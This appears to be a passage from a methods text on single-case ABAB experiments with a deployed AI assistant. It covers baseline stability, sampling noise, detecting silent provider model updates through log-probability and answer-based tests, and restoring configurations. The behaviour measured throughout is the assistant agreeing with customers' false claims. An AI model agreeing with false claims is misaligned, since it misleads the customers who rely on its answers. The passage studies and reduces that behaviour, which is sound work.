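Even with a perfect grader, the daily percentage will vary because the assistant's wording is partly random. Each answer counts as 1 if the assistant agrees and 0 if it does not. If the chance of agreement is 0.3, the variance of one answer is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average of 200 independent answers then has a standard deviation of √(0.21/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points. About 95% of sessions would fall between 24% and 36% even if the assistant had not changed.

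This calculation overstates the sampling noise, because it treats the prompts as a new random selection every day. Part of the 3.2 points would come from drawing easier prompts one day and harder ones the next. The engineer repeats the same 200, so that part disappears. If the assistant agrees with prompt i with probability pᵢ, the variance of the session's percentage is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 200² = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / 200,

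where p̄ is the average of these probabilities and V is their variance across the prompts. V cannot be negative, so 3.2 points is an upper bound.

Suppose the assistant agrees 90% of the time on 40 of the prompts and 15% of the time on the other 160. The average is still 30%, but the noise is only 2.4 points. In the extreme case, where it always agrees on 60 prompts and never on the other 140, every session gives exactly 30%.

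The upper bound covers only the noise from sampling answers. It excludes day-to-day changes in the underlying probabilities, such as those caused by a change in the search results or in how the provider runs the model. If the underlying rate varies between days with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each session has 2.4 points of sampling noise, session results will have a standard deviation of √(2.4² + 2²), or about 3.1 points. Sending 2,000 similar prompts instead of 200 would reduce the sampling noise to 0.8 points but the total only to about 2.1, because averaging out the variation between days requires measuring on more days.

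### When to run the sessions

One possible source of day-to-day variation is a regular cycle. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, with the same prompt and settings. They chose a problem that the model solved only some of the time, because one it always solved or always failed could not have revealed a cycle. They collected 6,930 answers and scored each from 0 to 1.

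The average score was 0.632, with no steady drift over the three months. Tschisgale and Wulff then split the series into waves of different lengths to look for repeating patterns, and found six that exceeded their significance threshold. Their periods were about 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 31 hours, 21 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None was exactly 24 hours, which they explain by a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. Together the six waves accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and moved the score by up to 0.14 between peak and trough.

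Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times in ways that lower answer quality, but their study did not test this. If they are right, a model running on a private machine should show no such cycle in quality.

The evidence for the cycles is weaker than these figures suggest. The analysis tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four would pass by chance. The paper mentions no correction for this. The total variation also looks much like ordinary sampling noise. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten answers would have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10 = 0.082 even if nothing changed over time. The strength of the six waves and their reported share of the variance imply that the actual standard deviation of the averages was about 0.083. Real cycles that explained a fifth of the variation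 would probably have raised it further above 0.082.

Guarding against cycles still takes little effort. Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to collect data at even intervals over one or more full weeks, at least daily and ideally hourly, with several repetitions each time. The engineer collects data at ten o'clock every morning, including weekends, and makes every phase a whole number of weeks.

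If the assistant agreed with false claims 5 percentage points less often at weekends, a baseline from Monday to Friday followed by new pages from Saturday to Wednesday would show a 2-point improvement even if the pages had no effect. Running each phase for whole weeks prevents this. Her results will still describe the assistant only at ten in the morning. If she wants them to cover the whole day, she can divide the 200 prompts at random among four fixed times without adding any prompts.

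### Deciding when the baseline is stable

Psychologists traditionally wait for what Murray Sidman in 1960 called a steady state. *Single-Subject Research Designs* says that the researcher changes the condition only once the behavior has become fairly consistent from one observation to the next. The textbook gives no number for "fairly consistent", which leaves room for wishful thinking. A researcher who is eager to begin can usually find three or four days in a row with similar results.

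The engineer writes down a rule before the first session. The baseline will last at least two full weeks. It is stable if the two weekly averages differ by no more than 3.5 points and no session is more than 10 points from the overall average. If it isn't stable, she will add a week and apply the rule to the latest two weeks. If it is still unstable after six weeks, she will report that the behavior was too unstable to study in this way.

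The limit of 3.5 points is based on the variation between sessions. If sessions have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the difference between two seven-session averages has a standard error of 3.2 × √(2/7) = 1.7 points. If the assistant did not change, this difference would still exceed 3.5 points about one time in 25.

These are her results, in percent:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Average |
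|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 34.5 | 29.5 | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| Week 2 | 32.5 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 32.0 | 30.1 |

The baseline passes easily. It also passes the Clearinghouse's check for a trend, with 0.59 against a cut-off of 0.85. The standard deviation of the 14 sessions is 3.2 points, the same as the upper bound on sampling noise, so sampling could explain all the variation. But if her prompts differ as much as in the example of the 40 and the 160, sampling accounts for only 2.4 points, and day-to-day changes of about 2 points make up the rest. Fourteen sessions are too few to estimate this split precisely.

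A stability rule of this kind catches large drifts but can miss small ones. If the assistant's rate were falling by half a point a day, the weekly averages would differ by 3.5 points, and the rule would detect the drift only about half the time. Two weeks with the new pages would then average 7 points below the baseline even if the pages had no effect. A shorter baseline would make such a drift even harder to detect. The engineer should plot the sessions as well as apply the rule, and she can check further by restoring the old pages later.

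With two weeks in each phase, the difference between the phase averages has a standard error of 3.2 × √(2/14), or about 1.2 points. She can therefore expect to detect an improvement of 5 points but not one of 1 point. This calculation assumes that one day's result does not help to predict the next, which she has to check in the analysis.

### Starting after a bad day

When the new pages go live matters as much as how long the baseline is. In practice, people change a system just after it has done something embarrassing, so regression toward the mean can look like an effect of the change.

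Suppose the assistant's underlying rate stays at 30% and daily sessions vary around it with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. About 3% of sessions, or roughly eleven days a year, will reach 36% or more. Those sessions average about 37%, and the sessions right after them average 30%. If the engineer puts the new pages up after such a day, she will see an average improvement of about 7 points even if the pages are useless.

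If m is the long-run average, x is today's score and r is the correlation between one session's score and the next, the best prediction for tomorrow is m + r(x − m). When r is zero, the score is expected to return to the average the next day. When bad days come in clusters and r is 0.5, it is expected to return halfway on the first day and half the remaining distance on the second. That gradual improvement can be even more misleading, because it looks like the effect of an intervention that takes a few days to work.

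A longer baseline reduces the problem. One session at 37% raises a five-session average by about 1.4 points and a fourteen-session average by 0.5. But it is better to set the start date by a rule that doesn't depend on the latest score, or to choose it at random. If a bad day prompted the study, the engineer should leave that day out and begin the baseline with the next session.

The same problem can arise in choosing prompts. Suppose the engineer had tried 1,000 messages, each with a 30% chance that the assistant would wrongly agree, and kept only the 300 or so where it did. On the next run it would agree with about 30% of those, so the rate would appear to fall from 100% even though the assistant hadn't changed. She can select difficult messages this way, but she must discard the answers she used to select them and measure the baseline from new answers.

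## Detecting version updates and deciding what they do to the study

The engineer now has a stable two-week baseline of about 30%. She plans four two-week phases, alternating the old help pages with the new ones. During those eight weeks the provider can change the assistant without telling her, so she needs a way to detect changes and a rule for how to respond to them.

### A changed setting or a different subject

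A version update can damage the study in two ways. It can change the conditions around the model, for example through a stricter filter or a new type of processor. This is an ordinary history effect, and the sessions before and after the update still test the same model. An update can also replace the model itself with new weights, so that the baseline comes from one subject and the later phases from another.

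Strictly speaking, her case is the whole deployed model, including the filter. But a new filter leaves the rest of the system unchanged, while new weights can change the answer to every prompt.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In *Model IDs and versioning*, it promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, occasionally causing minor differences in behavior. An engineer who uses such an ID can treat a shift in behavior as history, meaning an event outside the model, to the extent that she trusts the promise.

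She can't tell the two apart by the size of the shift. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial copies of Meta's open Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Some copies with the right name were further from the originals than a different model would have been. The paper also found that a short round of fine-tuning on computer code measurably changed how a model continued Wikipedia paragraphs, so a provider that retrains its model for programmers may also alter a support assistant.

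### Silent updates and mixed endpoints

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects a model's behavior without public disclosure. It examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one snapshot. Two published a list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. DeepSeek served ten successive releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. These figures describe what providers disclose, so they don't show how often providers make changes.

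Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company replaced the model behind the name "chat-latest" on November 24 and will keep updating it regularly. OpenAI had also replaced it on October 7, so an eight-week study that began on October 1 would have spanned both changes. The model's page, OpenAI's *chat latest*, explains that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but the only name it lists is "chat-latest".

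The best-known early evidence of changing behavior comes from a 2023 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They found that between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the study compared two explicitly different versions. It is therefore good evidence that a new version can behave very differently from its predecessor, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) nevertheless cite the code result in *Test Before You Deploy* as drift without any version change.

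Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect that the provider changed its infrastructure without announcing it. But they had only one function and a handful of runs, so ordinary randomness is at least as likely an explanation.

An endpoint can also serve two versions at once. Providers often release a model gradually, and OpenAI (2026) warned customers that availability might vary during the rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol. Routing errors can have a similar effect. At Anthropic in 2025, they affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that discloses in its responses how it routed a request.

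If a share w of requests goes to a new version with rate r₂ and the rest to the old version with rate r₁, the engineer measures

(1 − w)r₁ + w r₂.

Suppose the old version agrees with 30% of false claims and the new one with 20%. As the new version's share rises from 10% to 25%, 50% and 100%, her results fall to 29%, 27.5%, 25% and 20%. If the rollout begins on the day the new help pages go live, this drop will look like an improvement caused by the pages that took a while to appear. If the provider instead assigns each account to one version for a whole day, her sessions will jump between about 30% and 20%.

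### Tracking log probabilities

The engineer can't rely on her 200 false claims to detect an update, because the new pages are supposed to change those results. She needs some prompts that the pages cannot affect, sent to the same endpoint without the pages or the search tool. (In a multiple-baseline design, the tiers still waiting for the intervention do a similar job.)

The cheapest test uses the probabilities that a model computes for each possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" as a prompt and ask for one token of output. They repeat this, for example ten times on each of two dates.

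The values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because of the rounding described earlier. So the next step is to average each token's log probability over the ten requests. Providers return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, and if a token is missing from one response, Chauvin and colleagues fill in the lowest value in that response. They then take the absolute difference between the two dates for each token and average these differences:

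S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's averages on the two dates, and n is the number of tokens. In an invented example with three tokens, the first averages are −0.60, −1.20 and −2.30, and the later ones are −0.72, −1.05 and −2.15. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.15, so S is 0.14.

A permutation test then shows whether 0.14 is more than noise. If the endpoint has not changed, it should not matter which date each response came from. The experimenter pools all 20 responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.003.

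A single letter is enough because fine-tuning and similar changes usually alter all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, with 58 altered variants of each. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning but was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

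They also tracked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. They compared each 24 hourly responses with the next 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Since the endpoints were under observation for 42.8 years in total, the rate was 0.86 per endpoint-year. Providers differed widely:

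| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |

It is probably not luck that no changes were detected in OpenAI's endpoints. At the average rate, they would have had about six changes, with about a 0.3% chance of none. But a true rate of up to 0.43 changes a year would still produce none at least 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that endpoints change independently, which is doubtful when one company runs them all.

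Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The method has several limitations. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A change that only affects later tokens, such as one that shortens answers, can leave the first token unchanged. A prompt of "x" also won't trigger a new filter for messages about warranties. If a provider spreads a rollout evenly over two weeks, each day's change is only a fourteenth of the total and may never reach the threshold. An alarm doesn't show whether the weights or the serving software changed.

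### Methods that need only the answers

Most endpoints return only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a method for such endpoints that uses near-ties between tokens. The previous section treated near-ties as a nuisance because a rounding error can change which token the model picks, but a small change to the weights can do the same. The researchers send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that do not always produce the same first token, which they call border inputs. They sample each one 50 times for reference and later send it three more times. If a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now produces only one, the model has probably changed.

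Hourly monitoring with five border inputs would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. In tests on nine small models, a randomly chosen altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

The researchers then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One is certain, because the hosting company Together AI announced that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the 2025 figure. This does not mean that updates have become more common, because the endpoints and the detection rule were different.

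Gao and colleagues' model equality testing compares longer answers. The experimenter collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, or from one endpoint on two dates, and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the sources differ. With 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test detected a range of alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024.

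Later studies got weaker results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested whether the method could detect quantization, storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, the rate false alarms alone would produce. Both studies by Chauvin's group also found the method much less sensitive than their own, relative to cost.

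*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also objects that differences in serving software can make the test flag a model whose weights are correct. This is a serious flaw for an auditor checking whether a host is cheating, but it matters much less to the engineer, because a change in serving software is also a version update she wants to know about.

Whichever method she uses, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every day for 56 days, will produce about three false alarms even if nothing changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that accumulates evidence over successive checks and signals a change only when the total passes a threshold. In their trials, it detected a new model, new serving software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

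Leshin and colleagues also compared companies that host the same open model, Kimi K2. In November 2025 nearly every check of one host, DeepInfra, triggered an alarm, while the developer's own endpoint showed no change. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, looking for individual updates makes little sense, and the engineer would do better to switch hosts before starting the study. In December the monitor flagged another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. That switch is a history threat, because the machines changed while the model stayed the same.

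Tracking a second provider's model helps locate the cause of a change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models, most of them daily, from July to November 2024. On October 2, only GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly, because OpenAI had pointed the name "gpt-4o" to a newer snapshot. An earlier shift, on September 3, appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once, and the researchers could not explain it.

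Two rival companies are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day. A change in the researchers' own procedure seems more likely, and they did switch to a different Perplexity model on September 3. If they edited other parts of their software that day, the shift would be an instrumentation effect. This is a guess, and the only reason to suspect it is that the second company's models shifted too.

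### The chance of an update during the study

If updates arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Over eight weeks (0.153 years), that chance is 1 − e^(−0.132), or about 12%, at Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 average of 0.86 a year, and about 29% at Fireworks' rate of 2.2.

| Updates per year | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
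| 0.43 (upper limit for OpenAI) | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.86 (average) | 6% | 12% | 23% |
| 2.2 (Fireworks) | 16% | 29% | 49% |

An update is most harmful when it falls close to a phase change, because it can then be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. The chance that an update falls within three days of a given phase change is under 2% at the average update rate and about 4% at Fireworks' rate. Most updates will therefore fall well inside a phase, where the engineer has more options.

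These rates may not transfer to her endpoint. They cover only changes large enough to pass a strict threshold, on endpoints that return log probabilities, in the second half of 2025. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models, which many competing companies host on their own equipment. The rates exclude changes to search tools, memory, and filters that "x" does not trigger. The rate also isn't constant, since Nebius changed one endpoint three times between August and October. For a name like "chat-latest", the provider's own release history is a much better guide than any average.

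### When the average stays the same

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) suggests that an update may not be harmless even if the engineer's assistant still agrees with 30% of the false claims afterward. Cacioli put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of successive open models, ten times each, and calculated how often each model answered each question correctly. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

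To find out which questions had changed, Cacioli used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. It divides the change in a score by the standard error of that change, and a result above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable. Between the two Llama models, scores reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and worsened on 10.3%. Between the two Qwen models, they improved on 15.3% and worsened on 12.7%. The average gains were small because these changes mostly canceled out. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law.

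These counts probably include a lot of noise. Cacioli used a single standard error for all the questions in each pair, so a Llama question counted as changed if its accuracy moved by about 17 points. But for a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of ten answers has a standard error of √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22, so only a move of at least 44 points would be reliable. In Cacioli's check, shuffling the version labels could produce as many worsened questions as the Qwen pair had. Even so, the typical reliable change was 50 points for Llama and 90 for Qwen, and chance rarely produces shifts that large.

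The engineer's average could stay the same even if the assistant has stopped agreeing about warranties and started agreeing about delivery dates. If the new pages mainly clarify warranties, they would then have less to improve. She should therefore keep the results for each prompt, not just the average.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing updates to deployed systems, suggests a simple measure, which is the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions. The engineer has to allow for random variation when she uses it. In the earlier example, the assistant agreed 90% of the time on 40 prompts and 15% of the time on the other 160. Two sessions with the same version would then differ on

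[40 × 2(0.9)(0.1) + 160 × 2(0.15)(0.85)] / 200 = 24%

of the prompts. A difference of 24% across an update is therefore no sign of change, while 35% would be. A single run before and after is not enough to identify which prompts have changed. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of the reliably changed questions, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable.

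### Rules for a detected update

The engineer should write her rules for version updates before the first session, including the threshold for an alarm. She must apply them based on the model's responses to the separate monitoring prompts, never on the percentage of false claims. If she could declare an update whenever a session surprised her, she could discard any result she disliked.

| What happened | What to do |
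|---|---|
| A fault lasted a few days and the monitoring results then returned to normal | Discard the affected sessions, replace them and report them separately |
| An update during the first baseline | Restart the baseline |
| An update inside a later phase, with the same weights | Extend the phase to two full weeks after the update, and compare the next phase only with those weeks |
| An update at or near a phase change, with the same weights | Do not count that phase change as a demonstration; add a phase |
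| New weights, but the old snapshot is still available | Return to the old snapshot and discard the sessions in between |
| New weights, and the old version is gone | Stop, treat the new version as a new case and repeat the experiment |

All of these rules avoid comparing sessions from opposite sides of an update. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice for monitoring in general, where old calibrations may need to be suspended and rebuilt after a detected change. Leshin and colleagues' monitor likewise uses the latest measurement as its new baseline after each alarm.

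Discarding sessions is the easiest rule to abuse, so it should apply only to temporary faults and to updates that the provider or the engineer reverses, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update in 2025. If the engineer drops three days, she should extend the phase so that it still covers each weekday equally. Restarting the baseline adds at most a few weeks to the study, and she loses no demonstrations of an effect because she hasn't introduced the intervention yet.

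When an update coincides with a phase change, the engineer can add another phase change to replace it. Suppose the new pages reduce agreement from 30% to 22%, but on the morning she introduces them for the second time, the provider installs a filter that lowers every result by 6 points. Agreement falls from 30% to 16%, and she can't tell from these data how much of the 14-point drop is due to the pages. If she adds a fifth phase with the old pages, agreement rises to 24%. Both 16% and 24% come from after the update, so the 8-point difference is due to the pages.

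Often the researcher won't know whether the weights changed. Unless the provider has promised to keep them fixed, it is safer to assume they did. If she is wrong, she has spent several weeks repeating an experiment on the same model, which is better than presenting two models' combined results as one model's.

Returning to the old snapshot may mean changing hosts, because companies retire models on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon listed it until September. But another host may use different filters or serving software, so moving there is itself an update, and the engineer needs a new baseline there before she continues.

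### Repeating the experiment on the next version

When an update ends one experiment, the engineer can start another. The first experiment showed at most that the new pages helped one version of the assistant. The retailer will keep its help pages through many versions, so it is more useful to know whether they keep helping. The engineer can find out by repeating the experiment on each new version with the same prompts, phases and grading rule, collecting a new baseline each time.

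A few successes do not support a very general claim. Three successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time if the pages worked on only 37% of versions, and ten in a row would happen as often if they worked on 74%. These limits hold only if the versions are a random sample of those the retailer will use, but successive releases from one company tend to resemble one another. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family produced more similar text than models of the same size from different families.

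Repetition within a family therefore supports predictions about that family's next version better than predictions about a competitor's model. Cacioli's results also suggest this, since the questions that changed between the Llama models correlated only weakly (0.11) with those that changed between the Qwen models. If the retailer is considering switching providers, one repetition on the other company's model will be more informative than a fourth on the current model.

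The engineer should report the effect for each version separately. Reductions of 8, 7 and 9 points average 8, and so do reductions of 16, 8 and 0, but the second set suggests that the pages are becoming less useful. A reduction of zero should also be read alongside the baseline. If the newest version agrees with only 2% of false claims under the old pages, the new pages have almost nothing to correct, and the experiment can't show whether they would have helped a weaker model.

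## Introducing, withdrawing and reintroducing a change

Once the baseline is recorded and the monitoring prompts are running, the engineer can put up the new help pages. At each change of phase, she needs to be sure that only the pages have changed, and that the assistant is using the old pages when she thinks it is.

### The procedure

The ABAB sequence takes seven steps:

1. Log the configuration. The engineer saves the model ID, the full system prompt, the settings, the list of tools and a copy of every help page. For each file she also records a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes a single character.
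2. Record the first baseline until it meets the stability rule.
3. Introduce the change and nothing else. New pages make the search tool rebuild its index, and a fresh index could improve the answers by itself. She therefore had the tool rebuild its index from the old pages just before the baseline began. Her colleagues have agreed to leave the assistant alone until the study ends.
4. Wait until the results with the new pages are stable.
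5. Restore the earlier configuration from the saved copies, and rebuild the index again.
6. Verify the restoration before the next session. Matching hashes show that the old files are back, but not that the assistant is using them. She also asks it a few questions that the two sets of pages answer differently, such as where to send a warranty form.
7. Reintroduce the new pages exactly as before and wait for stability again.

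Rebuilding the index for the old pages too applies a general recommendation from *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff, 2013) that the baseline include everything except the active ingredient. In the paper's example of a text-message program to reduce smoking, participants get messages about other subjects during the baseline. Similarly, someone testing a new line in a system prompt could replace it with a neutral line of the same length during the A phases.

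Dallery and colleagues also give an example of a stability rule, but warn that no such rule is universal. The researcher may change conditions if the first two and last two data points in a block of five are within 15% of each other and there is no trend toward the expected effect. A percentage rule like this would be awkward for the engineer because the permitted difference shrinks faster than the sampling noise as agreement falls. If agreement falls from 30% to 18%, the permitted difference shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.7, while the upper bound on sampling noise falls only from 3.2 points to 2.7. Her own rule avoids this problem by using fixed numbers of points.

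### What would count against the new pages

Before the first change, the engineer writes down which results would count against an effect. After the engineer introduces the new pages, agreement with false claims should fall below its baseline range within a few sessions. If it stays near 30%, or starts to fall only in the second week, the study has not shown that the pages had an effect. Kratochwill and colleagues accept a delayed effect more readily if the researcher predicted the delay and planned for it.

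When the old pages return, agreement should rise back to about 30%. If it doesn't, something other than the pages may have lowered it. When the new pages go up again, agreement should fall to roughly the same level as before. If it stayed near 30%, the first fall would look like a coincidence. A fall to 5% would also be a problem, because the same pages should have about the same effect both times. Kratochwill and colleagues count inconsistent results in matching phases as a failure to show an effect.

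They rate the evidence as strong if a study has at least three demonstrations and no failures, moderate if it has at least three demonstrations and at least one failure, and absent if it has fewer than three demonstrations. An ABAB study has only three phase changes, so a single failure takes it from strong evidence to none. An ABABAB study has five and can still reach a moderate rating after two failures. The two extra phases are worth adding if the engineer has reason to expect trouble, such as a provider that updates its models often.

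### The 24 sessions

So far the engineer has run a session every day. She and her colleague check part of each one by hand, so to save work she cuts back to Mondays, Thursdays and Sundays. Each two-week phase then has six sessions, on the same weekdays. She also keeps only those weekdays from the baseline. The six baseline sessions she keeps average 29.5%, and the eight she leaves out average 30.4%, so the choice makes little difference. Each weekly average now uses three sessions instead of seven, so she lets the two averages in a phase differ by up to 5.5 points instead of 3.5.

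These are the percentages of false claims that the assistant agreed with:

| Phase | Help pages | Mon | Thu | Sun | Mon | Thu | Sun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A (weeks 1–2) | Old | 32.0 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 29.5 |
| First B (weeks 3–4) | New | 20.5 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Second A (weeks 5–6) | Old | 27.0 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
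| Second B (weeks 7–8) | New | 18.5 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 |

The highest result with the new pages was 20.5% and the lowest with the old pages was 25.0%, so the two sets of results did not overlap. The changes were also immediate. Kratochwill and colleagues measure immediacy by comparing the last three sessions of one phase with the first three of the next. By this measure, agreement fell by 12.0 points, rose by 10.8 and fell again by 13.0.

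The second baseline also has to resemble the first. The What Works Clearinghouse checks this with the pairwise statistic it uses for baseline trend, but pairs every session in one baseline with every session in the other. Here the later session is lower in 22 of the 36 pairs and equal in one, which gives 0.63, well under the cut-off of 0.85.

The new pages therefore reduced agreement by about 12 points, unless outside events coincided with all three changes. If the engineer chose the dates of her phase changes at random, she can also use a randomisation test to calculate a p-value.

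### A second baseline that stays at 18%

Suppose instead that agreement had stayed at 18% after the old pages returned. The engineer would then have one demonstration and one failure. At least four explanations are possible, and each has its own check:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The assistant is still using the new pages, perhaps because the search tool kept stored copies | Read the search tool's log to see which version of each page it returned |
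| A version update lowered the rate at about the time the new pages first went up | Look for an alarm from the monitoring prompts at that time; if the earlier snapshot is still available, run it with the old pages and see whether agreement returns to 30% |
| The assistant saved notes in a persistent memory while the new pages were up | Run a session on a copy with an empty memory |
| The measure changed, because the grader became more lenient or some of the false claims became true | Regrade answers from both phases together, and compare the claims with current company policy |

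The 18% supports a different conclusion in each case. If the old pages never came back into use, the engineer can discard these sessions, restore the old pages properly and continue the experiment. If a version update caused the drop, she has no evidence that the new pages had any effect. If the assistant saved notes, the new pages may have worked so well that their effect continued after they were withdrawn, but a withdrawal design can't show this.

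Putting the new pages up again would not help her decide, because all four explanations predict about 18% in that phase too. She should run the checks first, starting with the search log, which takes a few minutes to read.

### A second baseline that returns only to 24%

A partial return is harder to interpret. Suppose the six sessions of the second baseline had been 22.5, 26.0, 23.0, 25.5, 22.0 and 25.0, which average 24%. All six are higher than any session with the new pages, so taking the pages down had an effect. But the pairwise comparison with the first baseline gives 0.93, which fails the check. The What Works Clearinghouse still accepts such a study as evidence, though not with its top rating, and notes that comparisons with an incomplete baseline understate the effect.

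In research on people, behavior often returns only partway to its baseline after a treatment is withdrawn. Dallery and colleagues describe a study in which four teenagers with diabetes could earn vouchers for testing their blood glucose. They averaged 1.7 tests a day during the baseline, 5.7 with the vouchers and 3.1 after the vouchers stopped, so they kept about a third of the improvement. Perhaps testing had partly become a habit. An assistant with fixed weights and no memory can't form habits, so if its behavior returns only partway, the engineer has to look for another cause.

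An average can hide a slow recovery. Session results of 19, 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29% also average 24%, but the steady rise suggests that the effect was still wearing off when the phase ended. This could happen if the search tool replaces its stored copies a few at a time. Researchers can check for this by plotting the sessions in order and, if the results are rising, extend the phase until they level off.

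She may also have restored only some of the pages. Agreement would then return to its old level on some topics and stay low on others. If it has recovered on the warranty prompts but not on the delivery prompts, she should look for a delivery page that she forgot to restore.

Alternatively, the search tool may run on several servers, only some of which have the old pages. If 48% of requests still reach the new pages, the expected rate is 0.48 × 18 + 0.52 × 29.5 = 24%. In that case, the search log will contain both versions of the same page on the same day, on every topic.

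Finally, a version update may have lowered the rate by about 5 points regardless of which pages are in use. The monitoring prompts may reveal the update. Unlike with the 18% baseline, the second B phase also helps identify the cause. If the effects of the update and the new pages add up, agreement will fall to about 12% in that phase. If the cause was an incomplete restoration, agreement will return to about 18%, as in the first B phase.

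### Which changes an experimenter can undo

A withdrawal design is possible only if the experimenter can remove the change and the behavior depends on present conditions. *Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders* used a withdrawal design (ABAB) because the researchers could easily stop the self-monitoring and video modeling they were testing, and because they expected the teenagers' conversation to respond to their current surroundings.

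Most changes to a deployed model satisfy the first condition, though often with a complication:

| Change | Can the experimenter undo it? | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | Yes, by deleting it | Conversations already under way still contain answers written under the old instruction |
| The effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons | Yes, by restoring the earlier value | If she relied on the default, the provider may have changed it |
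| Steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations as it runs | Yes, by no longer adding it | The serving software may reuse stored calculations that include the pattern |
| A detachable adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones | Yes, by unloading it | If she merged it into the original weights, subtracting it leaves rounding errors, so she should reload the originals |
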